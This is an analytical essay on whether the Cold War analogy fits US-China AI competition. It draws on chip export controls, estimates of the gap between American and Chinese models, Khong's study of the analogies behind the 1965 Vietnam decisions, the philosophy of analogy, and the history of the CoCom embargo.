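# Does the Cold War Analogy Fit AI Competition?

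## The claim that AI competition is a new Cold War

The term "AI Cold War" likens the rivalry between the United States and China over artificial intelligence (AI) to the Cold War, the contest between the United States and the Soviet Union, with their allies, from about 1947 to 1991. Historians, senators, technology executives and journalists have all drawn the comparison, some as a warning and others to urge action. In July 2026, *Are the US and China entering an AI Cold War?* (Combs, 2026) reported a software chief executive's view that companies could become caught in the middle.

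The comparison is a historical analogy, an inference that two situations alike in some known respects are also alike in another. People draw advice from it because, if this is a second Cold War, the embargoes, alliances and arms treaties of the first look like tested methods. Studies of past decisions suggest some caution, since officials have often misjudged how far such similarities extend.

### The two rivalries

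The Cold War set a liberal democracy with a market economy against a one-party communist state with a planned one. The two economies were barely connected, and the Soviet one was smaller. Niall Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, said in a 2023 interview with the institution that the Soviet economy peaked at 44 per cent of the size of the American one. Each power led a military alliance, NATO from 1949 and the Warsaw Pact from 1955. The two powers backed opposite sides in wars from Korea to Afghanistan but avoided open war with each other, in large part because each could destroy the other with nuclear weapons. The United States had the atomic bomb to itself only from August 1945 to August 1949. The race that followed produced 70,000 nuclear weapons, according to *Stop the emerging AI cold war* (Garcia, 2021).

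The present rivalry is over AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models, and over the models themselves. No country makes the best chips alone. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them; TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan; and the finest circuits require lithography machines from ASML, a Dutch firm. China cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, so, as Ferguson (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, it cannot make advanced chips at scale and at a reasonable cost. But it leads in electricity generation, the speed at which it builds data centres, and the supply of metals such as gallium and germanium. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defence, wrote in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that American firms control roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and Chinese firms around 10 per cent.

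The best-known American models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. China has more contenders, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) compares three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. Estimates of the gap between the two countries differ. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Stanford University's AI Index describes the gap as "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). The estimates differ partly because one is in months and the other is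 in test scores, and a small difference in score can take months to make up. The two sources also disagree about whether a Chinese model has ever held the lead.

It is also unclear whether China is catching up or falling further behind. In September 2026, the Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that China was closing the gap. Two months later, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months, citing pressure from chip controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on a stronger model's outputs). China seems to be some months behind, and nobody in this literature puts the current gap in years.

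In November 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found that American businesses already make wide use of Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. This has no Soviet counterpart. The committee attributed the models' adoption to low cost, ease of customisation and near-frontier performance, and conceded that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price the market wanted.

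### Where the phrase came from

People were comparing AI competition to the Cold War shortly before they began calling it a new Cold War. In 2017, Russian President Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would become the ruler of the world. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) cited that remark alongside an argument from Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, that the United States needed a national strategy for AI as it had once needed one for space.

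*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks (2025), two scholars of technology and development, gives the fullest account of the phrase and traces it to an October 2018 *Wired* article by Nicholas Thompson and Ian Bremmer, "The AI Cold War That Threatens Us All". Thompson and Bremmer pointed to an essay on the dangers of AI that Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, had published earlier that year. By the summer, they wrote, talk of a new cold war arms race over AI was all over the American media.

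Bryson and Malikova (2021), in *Is There an AI Cold War?*, suspect that the term spread by another route, through Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former Google executive whose book on the two "AI superpowers" appeared in September 2018. Chandler (2018), in *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*, summarised the book's picture of two giants forcing smaller countries to align. If Lee did spread the phrase, he did so against his own wishes, because he thought AI resembled the arrival of electricity far more than nuclear weapons. This objection, the main argument against the analogy, dates from the same time as the phrase. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, made much the same case in the month Lee's book appeared, arguing that a general-purpose technology would draw many countries into the contest, not just two.

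Scholars were slow to adopt the term "AI Cold War". *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (Heeks and He, 2024), an earlier version of the review, counted 12 sources in Google Scholar that used it in 2019 and 24 in 2023. Cold War comparisons were far more common in politics. During Donald Trump's first term, *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence* (Hass and Balin) described them as near-daily. When DeepSeek released a strong, cheap model in January 2025, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) recounts the episode as an example of a question nobody examined.

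Chinese officials reject the label. He and Heeks report that Beijing has accused "some political forces in the US" of pushing the two countries towards a new Cold War, and that it criticizes American limits on chips and investment as "cold war mentality". He and Heeks think this habit has probably helped to spread the phrase.

### Ferguson: alike enough for the name

Ferguson is the best-known defender of the comparison. He applies it to the whole US-China relationship and, lately, to AI specifically. He dates the start of "Cold War II" to 2019. The UnPopulist's *Niall Ferguson*, a hostile essay, lists the evidence he gave at the time: a trade war, bipartisan American agreement on confronting China, and the dispute over Beijing's treatment of the Uighur minority.

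He argues that a second cold war need not be identical to the first to deserve the name. The two world wars also differed, he says, but were similar enough that nobody disputes the numbering. In his slides in LSE's *Cold War II or World War III*, he cites the proverb about something that looks, swims and quacks like a duck, then lists similarities ranging from Taiwan and Marxist-Leninist ideology to quantum computing and hypersonic missiles. He takes his definition from George Orwell, who in 1945 described a cold war as "a peace that is no peace".

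Orwell's definition is so broad that Ferguson can concede major differences between the two rivalries and still call the present one a cold war. In the Hoover Institution interview, he grants that China's economy, by one measure, passed America's in 2014, which the Soviet economy never came close to doing. He also grants that Chinese and American societies are intertwined on a scale unknown in the first Cold War. He counts both differences as reasons to expect a more dangerous contest. But the definition's breadth also weakens his argument. Almost any long armed hostility between nuclear powers would satisfy it, so knowing that the present rivalry does is little help in predicting how embargoes or alliances will work.

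Ferguson also uses the analogy to forecast. In 2023 he compared the war in Ukraine to the Korean War and said a "Taiwan semiconductor crisis", the counterpart of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, was highly likely before 2030. In his 2026 paper he argues that the danger is now closer, because American models have such an advantage in finding software flaws that China has reason to move before the United States can exploit it. He thinks China's obvious goal would be control of Taiwan's chip factories. He recommends détente, the easing of tension that the superpowers reached in the 1970s, this time built on AI arms control.

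Ferguson's dates are inconsistent, though. In the same paper he likens the present to 1945–49, when only one side had the bomb, and to the eve of 1962, when both had it. His advice on arms control may be good, but it goes against the Cold War precedent. He notes that the Soviets would not discuss limits until they had caught up, yet he says China needs to discuss them now because it is behind.

Others base the claim on ideology. Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, fears that Beijing will use AI to replace liberal societies with its own totalitarian model.

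### Kahl: no single race

The title of the White House's July 2025 AI plan refers to winning the race. Kahl objects in *Foreign Affairs* that this treats AI as the government once treated the space race or the nuclear build-up, with one finish line and one victor. He sees several contests going on at once, over the most advanced models, over chips and data centres, over whose technology the rest of the world adopts, and over the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one does not bring a lead in the others. Kahl and Jim Mitre had earlier counted at least five contests in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. Kahl thinks the most likely result is an "asymmetric" bipolarity, in which American firms stay ahead in advanced services while Chinese firms spread cheaper models abroad and put AI into machines.

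Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* adds that even a real lead may not last, citing the four-year U.S. nuclear monopoly as precedent. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, go further and argue that the race is not worth running.

These are good objections to the word "race", but they are weaker against "Cold War", because the historical Cold War had no finish line either. The superpowers competed in missiles, growth rates, space flight and influence over newly independent states, and the Soviet Union could lead in one while trailing in the rest. Kahl's forecast of two dominant powers with different strengths is closer to that history than the White House's slogan is.

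### He and Heeks: what the phrase does

He and Heeks ask how people justify the AI Cold War narrative, how they attack it, and whom it serves. They searched Google Scholar and Web of Science for "AI cold war" and screened the results by headline, then by content. They dropped business uses of the term and papers on other pairs of rivals, such as Russia and the United States, which left 62 publications up to 2024. Policy documents that mention the phrase were too numerous to search systematically, so they chose papers from government agencies, congressional commissions and think tanks, partly by following the scholars' references. This method is suited to mapping the arguments, but it cannot show how common each view is, because a search for a slogan will turn up many authors who use it to attack it.

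Supporters of the Cold War narrative point out that most AI is dual-use, with civilian and military applications, and that software is harder to contain within borders than missiles are. They also cite the military plans of the United States and China. Critics make three main replies: that the narrative exaggerates Chinese capabilities, much as Americans once feared a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" that did not exist; that it serves particular interests; and that it does harm by feeding militarisation, obstructing joint research and pressuring third countries to choose sides.

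The charge of exaggeration has held up least well. The most concrete evidence for it comes from Bryson and Malikova, who compared regions by the patents and September 2020 stock-market value of every company with at least two international AI patents in 2019. The United States was far ahead of everyone, Europe roughly matched China in patents, and the rest of the world outweighed those two combined. They concluded that the data gave no support to the picture of two AI powers. That picture has considerably more support for leading models in 2026. Ferguson notes that the best model from Mistral, which he considers Europe's one real AI company, ranked 114th on a public leaderboard. The two-power picture still fits chips badly, given what Taiwan and the Netherlands contribute.

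According to He and Heeks, critics who think the claim serves particular interests mostly point to large American technology firms, which stand to gain lighter regulation and more public money. In China, the critics point to the central government, which uses the threat to mobilise local officials, companies and the public. Some of this is only inferred from who benefits. Bryson and Malikova noticed that talk of an AI cold war grew in the months before the European Union announced new digital laws in December 2020, and asked whether some of it was meant to disrupt them. They did not claim to have proved this, and Malikova works for the European Commission's competition department. There is firmer evidence that executives use the argument. The Markup describes a "China defense" that Mark Zuckerberg and others took to Congress, arguing that regulating their companies would let China win. The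 claim could be true even if companies profit from it, so the comparison with the Cold War has to be tested separately.

### Three claims under one name

People who speak of an AI Cold War may be claiming any of three things, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence of another.

The mildest version of the claim is that the rivalry is intense. Hardly anyone disputes this, and Ferguson's evidence from 2019 supports it well. But a rivalry can be intense without being a cold war. Britain and Germany were bitter naval rivals before 1914, yet they traded heavily with each other.

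A stronger claim is that the rivalry is structured like the Cold War, with states withholding technology, forming groups, disciplining allies and meeting their opponents in broadly the way they did then. The historical record can settle much of this.

The boldest claim is that AI competition will follow the same course as the Cold War, with a crisis like the one over Cuba, then détente, and perhaps the eventual collapse of one side. Even a close structural match between the two rivalries would not establish this. The Cold War happened only once, and one case is not enough to determine which of its features produced its outcome.

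### Four tests

One can check the claim about structure by comparing four features of the Cold War with the record since 2022, because each feature left a record of laws, memberships, contracts or votes. Nuclear deterrence is not one of the four because both rivalries clearly have it.

AI competition has to be compared with the Cold War as it actually was. The Western embargo, which governments coordinated through a committee called CoCom, leaked and had exceptions. West European allies bought Soviet gas, many states joined neither side, and both superpowers sat in the United Nations throughout. In the popular image, the embargo was sealed, two solid blocs divided the world, allies obeyed, and the enemies did not talk. Anyone who compares today's rivalry with that image will see differences from the Cold War that do not exist.

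| Feature | Counts for the analogy | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Technology denial: keeping equipment, components or know-how from a rival | The United States and its allies keep up shared controls for many years, and China stays well behind in the restricted technology despite leaks | Washington itself sells China chips close to its best, allies go their own way, or China catches up under the controls |
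| Blocs: groups whose members owe a leading power obligations that exclude joining the rival group | States that join one group stay out of the other, or pay a price for joining both | States belong to both groups and neither leader makes them choose |
| Porous alliances: alliances whose members keep substantial ties with the rival | Allies trade with China and quarrel with Washington about it, but hold back the most sensitive goods and remain allies | Allies sell China the most sensitive goods too, or give up the wider trade altogether |
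| Universal forums: bodies open to all states, the rivals included | Both powers stay in and reach limited agreements there | One of them walks out, or serious business on AI moves to groups that shut the rival out |

Some of these criteria are counterintuitive. Chip smuggling isn't evidence against the analogy, because the Soviet Union smuggled too, but licensed sales of top chips are. Kahl reports that in December 2025 Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, the company's second most powerful AI chip. Neutral states don't count for or against the analogy, since the Cold War had many of them. Stronger evidence against rival blocs is a country's membership in both Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains, and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in 2026.

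During the Cold War, allies neither simply obeyed their superpower nor ignored it, so the analogy is weaker if allies in the AI competition are more obedient or more indifferent than that. The analogy is stronger if the rivals denounce each other in international forums but still sign agreements there. Although that outcome sounds the friendliest, it is how the United States and the Soviet Union behaved.

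## How policymakers have used and misused historical analogies

The best-documented case of officials reasoning from history is the American decision in July 1965 to send large ground forces to Vietnam. In *Analogies at War*, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong (1992) reconstructs the decision from declassified papers and interviews with senior officials, and argues that comparisons with Korea, Munich and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu can explain it. Anyone who draws policy advice from the Cold War today reasons in the same way.

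### Vietnam, July 1965

By the summer of 1965 South Vietnam's government was losing to the Viet Cong, communist guerrillas backed by North Vietnam. The United States had nearly 70,000 troops in the country. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, wanted to send 100,000 more and call up 235,000 reservists. President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers argued over the plan on 21 July, and the US State Department's *Notes of Meeting* record much of what they said.

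Most of the advisers saw Korea as the natural comparison for Vietnam. Communist North Korea had invaded the South in 1950, and by 1953 an American-led force had restored roughly the old border. Officials who saw Vietnam as a second Korea defined the conflict as one state's attack on another, though they could have called it a civil war. That definition set the stakes, because they could expect an aggressor who won in Vietnam to try again elsewhere. They also thought American troops could save South Vietnam because American troops had saved South Korea.

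The Munich analogy made the stakes seem even higher. In 1938 Britain and France had let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and a world war began within a year. Henry Cabot Lodge, Johnson's choice as ambassador to Saigon, told the meeting that staying out carried the greater risk of a third world war, and likened it to "our indolence at Munich". Johnson shared this fear, writing in *Johnson Recalls His Decision to Commit Troops* that he was convinced retreat "would open the path to World War III". The analogy implies only that giving way will fail, not that a war can be won, but to someone who believes it, even a doubtful war can look worth fighting.

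George Ball, the under secretary of state, instead compared the American position to that of the French. In 1954 the Viet Minh, the communist-led independence movement, had overrun the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, and France soon gave up its war in Indochina. If the comparison held, the Americans faced an enemy with deep local roots and would probably lose, while leaving would do them limited harm. Ball asked whether the Viet Cong would avoid battle, as he said they had against the French. General Earle Wheeler replied that constant harassment would force them to fight somewhere. In a memorandum from about the same time, which the legal-history website Famous Trials reproduces from the Pentagon Papers, Ball called a deep commitment to a land war "a catastrophic error".

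He also drew a different lesson from Korea than his colleagues, who remembered how the war had ended more than what it had been like to live through. He showed Johnson a chart comparing American casualties in Korea with public support for the war, and warned that a long fight in Vietnam would bring pressure to escalate.

Three weeks earlier, McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, had argued that the likeness to France was superficial, in a memo published by Digital History as *France in Vietnam, 1954, and the U.S. in Vietnam, 1965* (1965). France, he wrote, had been a colonial power trying to reimpose its rule, divided at home and worn down by seven years of war. The United States had come at the request of successive Saigon governments, and 62 per cent of Americans approved of Johnson's handling of the crisis.

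Most of the differences Bundy cited between the French and American wars were real, but they did not support his conclusion. He was comparing France at the end of its war with the United States near the start of its own. French opinion had soured as the war dragged on, and American opinion later soured too. His troop figures were no more reassuring. France and its local allies had fielded 470,000 men against 350,000 and still had no prospect of victory. In 1965 the Americans and South Vietnamese had 320,000 against perhaps 194,000 Viet Cong, but Bundy left North Vietnam's regular army of more than 300,000 out of the enemy count. If that army joined the fighting, the enemy would outnumber the allies, which had not happened to the French.

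On 28 July Johnson announced an increase to 125,000 troops, with more to follow, but did not call up the reserves. The last American combat troops left in 1973, and South Vietnam fell in 1975.

### Did the analogies shape the decision?

Khong lists six ways policymakers use analogies. They use them to define the situation, judge the stakes and find a course of action, and then to assess how likely each option is to succeed, whether it is morally right and what dangers it carries. Johnson's advisers used the Korean War in all six ways. The comparison made intervention in Vietnam look like the defence of a victim. It also pointed to a specific danger, because China had entered the Korean War when American troops pushed deep into North Korea in late 1950.

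By the end of July 1965, Johnson was choosing among five courses in Vietnam. He could withdraw, hold at the present level, give the commanders more troops without a national mobilisation, declare an emergency and call up the reserves, or try to break North Vietnam with heavy bombing. The Munich analogy rules out withdrawal but gives no reason to prefer one forceful option to another. Dien Bien Phu favours withdrawal. Khong argues that Korea points to the course Johnson took, more troops without mobilisation, because it gave him reason to think that ground troops could succeed and to avoid anything that might bring China in.

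Sceptics reply that leaders decide first and look for precedents afterwards. Khong answers that officials used these analogies in secret meetings, where they had no public to win over, and that the analogies fit the details of the choice as well as its general direction. He adds that officials kept using them after colleagues had pointed out the flaws. Ball had written in October 1964 that South Vietnam differed from Korea because the United Nations had backed the Korean War, the government in Seoul had been stable, and North Korea had openly sent an army across a border. Khong explains this persistence with findings from psychology that people tend to pick a precedent for its surface resemblance and then interpret new information to fit it.

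Officials also use analogies to persuade one another, so using one in private is weaker evidence than it seems that the analogy shaped their choice. Lodge, for example, brought up Munich while pressing Johnson for a decision. A match between the analogy and the option chosen is better evidence, but other factors could also explain the choice. Johnson had domestic reasons to avoid mobilisation, and at the end of the July meeting he complained that the war was drawing attention from his economic and health programmes.

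Gavan Duffy, another political scientist, objected more broadly that Khong gave too much weight to individuals' reasoning and too little to the structures within which they acted. In *The Agent–Structure Debate and America's Vietnam Options*, Khong (2002) replied that Duffy had failed to judge the book by the outcomes it set out to explain. His point is that a general commitment to containing communism can explain why Washington cared about Vietnam but fits several of the five options equally well. In *The Agent-Structure Co-Constitution and the Vietnam Commitment Decisions*, Duffy (2003) was unpersuaded and called the division between agency and structure false. Khong probably cannot show that Johnson would have withdrawn had nobody mentioned Korea, but he makes a good case that the comparison narrowed the options that looked sensible.

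The notes also show how selectively people can apply a comparison. When Johnson asked whether leaving Vietnam would be like leaving Korea, one of the two Bundy brothers in the room said the cases were "not analogous", because Korea had a settled status quo. Ball replied that Vietnam would cost more. The lack of a settled status quo in Vietnam was also a reason to doubt that intervention would work there as it had in Korea.

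### How to check an analogy

Philosophers have tried to say what separates a good analogy from a bad one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), by Paul Bartha, credits the basic vocabulary to the economist John Maynard Keynes. Mary Hesse later developed it in her work on scientific models. The positive analogy is the set of features that two cases share, and the negative analogy is the set known to differ. The neutral analogy is the set of features of the older case that may or may not have a counterpart in the new one. Someone who forecasts by analogy claims that one of these neutral features will also appear in the new case.

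Counting similarities doesn't work as a way to judge the forecast, because an extra similarity can weaken the conclusion. Bartha gives the example of microbes in Antarctica's frozen lakes, which some take as a sign that there could be life on Mars. Mars is more like Antarctica today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But Mars was more likely to support life then, because cold makes life harder.

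Hesse therefore required a causal relation between the shared features and the predicted one. Bartha's condition is slightly looser. He requires a clear connection between them in the original case, which in mathematics might be a proof, and no critical difference that would break that connection in the new case. For political forecasts, the connection has to be causal in practice, because nothing else would justify applying the prediction to the new case.

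Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught the uses of history to officials at Harvard, turned similar concerns into a routine in *Thinking in Time* (1986). They advised officials to write down what is known, unclear and presumed about the present situation before looking for precedents, and then to list the likenesses and differences between then and now. They also recommended asking what new information would change one's mind, a question that Russell Alexander, a public-health expert, had raised in 1976, when American officials feared that swine flu would repeat the 1918 pandemic. The government went ahead with mass vaccination, and the pandemic never came.

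### An example: technology denial

Support for chip controls often rests on the inference that because technology denial weakened the Soviet Union, it will weaken China. The methods can be applied to this inference. Like the Soviet Union, China is a one-party communist state and a rival of the United States, and Washington and its allies have withheld dual-use technology from both. These similarities make the comparison natural, but few of them explain how denial would do damage.

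| | Soviet Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Western states restricted technology for decades, Soviet computing fell behind, and the state collapsed in 1991 | It cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, but its best AI models trail American ones by months |
| Unclear | How much of the lag the embargo caused | How long the controls will last, and how soon Chinese firms can replace what they cannot buy |
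| Presumed | With free access to Western technology, Soviet industry would have kept up | Advanced chips will remain the main limit on AI |

The technology embargo preceded the Soviet collapse, but so did other problems, including a planned economy that made poor use of the technology it did acquire. If Soviet computing would have lagged anyway, the Soviet case is not evidence that denying technology to China would weaken it.

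But if the embargo did real harm, whether China will suffer in the same way depends on how that harm came about. The embargo may have made advanced equipment slower and more expensive to get, which could well apply to China for as long as it cannot buy the most advanced Dutch machines. Or it may have hurt because Soviet industry could not produce good substitutes. In that case, China's competing private companies would be a critical difference, and controls might even help them by reserving the home market for their products.

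"Weaken" is also too broad a word. It covers both a delay of some months in AI and the collapse of a state, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The inference supports only the modest claim that denial can raise China's costs and slow it down for as long as it lacks substitutes. That claim is worth investigating, but it gives no reason to expect China to collapse as the Soviet Union did.

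Alexander's question about what evidence would change someone's mind also applies to the controls. Supporters should expect Chinese developers to report shortages of computing power and to fall further behind as their old stocks of chips run down. If the gap closed while the controls were tight, supporters would have to reconsider. People who think the controls are futile should also have to say what would change their minds.

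### What researchers take from the nuclear age

AI researchers borrow from the Cold War's nuclear history more than from any other part of it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for advice about governing AI. Sophia Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language papers and reports, then followed up their references. She included works that focused on AI risk or governance, engaged properly with a nuclear case or theory, and made recommendations. She counted Cold War dynamics as part of the nuclear domain because she considered them essential to fully understanding the history of nuclear technology.

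The works fall into four groups. Some look at the early years of nuclear technology, when scientists and governments first tried to control it. Others deal with strategy between rival powers, with international institutions and treaties, or with domestic safety rules. Hatz found broad agreement among scholars that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology, though its military uses may produce one.

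Critics often reject nuclear comparisons because the technologies differ so much. AI is software, it changes quickly, and private companies develop it. There is also no agreement about its dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. Hatz's main finding is that much of the literature doesn't depend on the two technologies being closely alike. Researchers adapt concepts from nuclear strategy, such as deterrence, and use past failures as warnings. They also point to the radical proposals of the 1940s to show that governments have seriously considered giving up control of a powerful technology.

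This is a fair defence of borrowing concepts and proposals, but it works less well for warnings, because a warning is also a forecast. One of Hatz's examples is the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international body control of dangerous nuclear activities. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom she reviews, argue that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that AI proposals that lock in one country's lead will look equally unfair to its rivals. They may be right, but only if that is why the plan failed and the same thing would happen again. Hatz's review can't settle this, because she selected works that drew recommendations from nuclear history and studied how they used the analogy, not how often their advice was sound.

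### Why one case is not enough

Several of the researchers Hatz reviews acknowledge that they are reasoning from a single case, with no counterfactuals to compare it with. This makes it hard to explain, for example, why the superpowers never went to war with each other directly. Five features of the period might have contributed: nuclear weapons, the presence of only two dominant powers, the distance between them, the lack of trade to quarrel over, and leaders who had recently lived through a world war.

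Any one of these five features, or any combination of them, might have kept the peace, so the Cold War is consistent with 31 possible explanations. The present rivalry shares the first three features, at least roughly, but not the last two. Only seven of the explanations rely solely on features that are still present, and those seven predict peace. The other 24 rely on at least one missing feature, so they give no assurance of peace. Some explanations are much better than others, and most scholars would put nuclear weapons near the top, so these counts are not odds. But the grounds for preferring one explanation to another have to come from outside the Cold War.

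An analogy can be useful for research even if it fails as a forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how some nineteenth-century physicists thought that atoms gave off light much as tuning forks give off sound, and searched the spectrum for musical patterns. Quantum theory later provided an entirely different explanation. Still, the comparison had helped them decide where to look, and they learned something when the patterns didn't match. The Cold War analogy can likewise help researchers decide what to examine, such as embargoes, alliances and forums, but it doesn't settle what they will find.

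### Other comparisons

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) rely mainly on nuclear arms control as a precedent. They leave out comparisons with chemical weapons treaties and telecommunications standards because, they say, these would fragment their argument. They are open about this choice and list important differences between AI and nuclear weapons, but a reader who sees only one precedent cannot tell which lessons depend on the choice of precedent.

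In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen notes that getting the atomic bomb first mattered enormously in the Second World War, but that it is less clear that coming second, third or fourth made so much difference during the Cold War. Whether AI is a race therefore depends partly on which of those conflicts today's competition resembles, and on whether AI will prove an even more important weapon than the bomb.

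The naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before 1914 is a useful comparison because the two countries, unlike the United States and the Soviet Union, traded heavily with each other. When war came, Britain found that it had depended on Germany for dyes, optical glass and engine magnetos, while Germany lost imports that the British navy could block. This is closer than the embargo on the Soviet Union to a world in which the United States can withhold chips and China can withhold gallium. It suggests that military rivals can trade for years and then stop suddenly, and that neither may understand its own dependence until then. But the comparison probably makes open war look too likely, because neither Britain nor Germany had nuclear weapons.

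Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, compares AI with earlier general-purpose technologies. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries gained a lasting advantage more by spreading such technologies across their economies than by inventing them first or dominating the newest industry. Spreading them took decades and large numbers of ordinary engineers. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine-based manufacturing. Japan excelled in electronics in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, where computers spread more widely.

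If Ding is right, a seven-month lead in the best models matters much less than how many firms use AI well, and chip controls matter mainly if they slow adoption. The writer Dan Wang, whom Roggeveen quotes, holds a similar view for different reasons. He doubts that either country will gain a decisive advantage from a single breakthrough, and expects Chinese laboratories to follow American ones closely. Ding's comparison would fail if AI brought a sudden and lasting military advantage, or if it spread so easily that skilled engineers no longer mattered. Evidence could show whether either condition holds, so these are better questions than whether AI competition "is" a cold war.

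Policymakers have more reason to trust a lesson when several historical comparisons support it. The Cold War, the Anglo-German rivalry and Ding's industrial cases all suggest that an early technical lead seldom lasts. The cases differ on how much damage an embargo does and whether trade will survive, so an official who consults only the Cold War will be too confident about both.

### Forecasts that change what happens

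Governments respond to forecasts about one another, and their responses can make those forecasts come true. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton called such predictions self-fulfilling prophecies. His example was a sound bank that fails because its depositors think it is failing and rush to withdraw their money.

Predictions of rival blocs could similarly help to create them. Suppose American officials expect the world to divide and so deny advanced chips to a country that buys Chinese equipment. That country now has less American technology to lose and more reason to turn to China. Chinese officials see the denial as an attempt to isolate China and offer the country better terms. When the country moves closer to China, American officials take this as proof that they were right, even though the pressure to choose a side, which critics of the Cold War narrative complain of, would have helped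 to cause the move.

Something like this happened before 1914. German leaders complained that their rivals were encircling them, but Germany's attempts to escape contributed to the encirclement. Its growing fleet and its challenges to France over Morocco drove Britain closer to France.

A forecast that the world will split into blocs can also make the split less likely, because a government that fears it may join both groups early, as insurance. The formation of rival groups is therefore ambiguous evidence that such forecasts are helping to create blocs. The order in which the groups began is also weak evidence. China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, five months before the American-led Pax Silica began, so the Chinese group's later start, in July 2026, does not show that Beijing was copying Washington. Finding out whether talk of blocs is helping to create them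 would require checking whether individual governments changed course before or after someone told them to choose a side.

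## The Western technology embargo against the Soviet bloc, 1949 to 1994

For 45 years, the United States and its allies used CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to try to keep military and dual-use technology from the Soviet bloc. The embargo probably slowed Soviet weapons development and made it more expensive. But much of the restricted technology got through anyway, members approved hundreds of exceptions, and nobody has managed to separate the embargo's effects from those of the Soviet economy's failings.

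### A committee without a treaty

American, British and French officials planned CoCom after the Second World War, brought in other West European governments, and opened it in Paris on 1 January 1950. By 1953 it had 15 members, including Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, the Office of Technology Assessment (1979) explained to Congress how CoCom worked. It had no treaty and probably no written agreement. Members agreed to follow rules they adopted unanimously, but they were not legally bound to, and the committee could not punish a government that broke them. West German officials thought CoCom would probably collapse if it were made formal, because parliaments would then have to debate an embargo that some governments preferred not to acknowledge.

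American aid helped hold the group together at first. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion, more than three times the value of Western Europe's trade with the East. The Battle Act provided for ending aid to countries that sold restricted goods to communist states, but the United States never cut off aid on those grounds. By 1955 Western Europe's trade with the East was worth more than the aid.

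CoCom kept three lists. The lists for weapons and nuclear materials caused little argument. The third covered dual-use industrial goods, such as jet engines and computers. Members agreed to ban the sale of some of these, to limit the quantity of others, and to report sales of the rest and watch how the buyers used them.

A company that wanted to sell a banned item could ask its government to seek an exception. CoCom representatives considered these requests every week, and a single objection could block a sale, but few governments objected. In 1974 CoCom considered 1,380 requests and refused 12. In 1977 it refused 31 out of 1,087, and the United States objected to 30 of the 31. Yet American companies received about half of all exceptions, largely because they led the world in computers. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) puts the number of exceptions in the thousands each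 year. The Office of Technology Assessment's counts are lower, with a peak of 1,646 approvals in 1975. The value of approved sales rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977.

Important sales included precision machines for making ball bearings, which the Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell to the Soviets. The machines probably helped them improve the guidance of their missiles. Licensed sales to a rival are therefore consistent with Cold War practice, but today's chip sales could differ in their scale and in how close the chips are to America's best.

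The United States was the only CoCom member that required licences for re-exports, according to the GAO, Congress's auditing agency. A French firm, for example, needed Washington's permission to resell controlled American equipment abroad, and other governments took this as a sign of distrust. They also resented American delays. CoCom was supposed to decide on a request within 18 days, but the United States missed the deadline more often than any other member, and the GAO found that some American officials had never heard of the deadline. Some Europeans suspected Washington of stalling to help American exporters.

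### The embargo on China

During the Korean War, CoCom's members set up a second committee, ChinCom, to run a stricter embargo on China and North Korea. According to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, ChinCom was meant to punish China for its part in the war, whereas CoCom was meant for a long contest with another superpower. Members dropped the extra restrictions, known as the "China differential", in 1957. The United States kept its own stricter rules, which banned almost all trade with China, until Richard Nixon's presidency.

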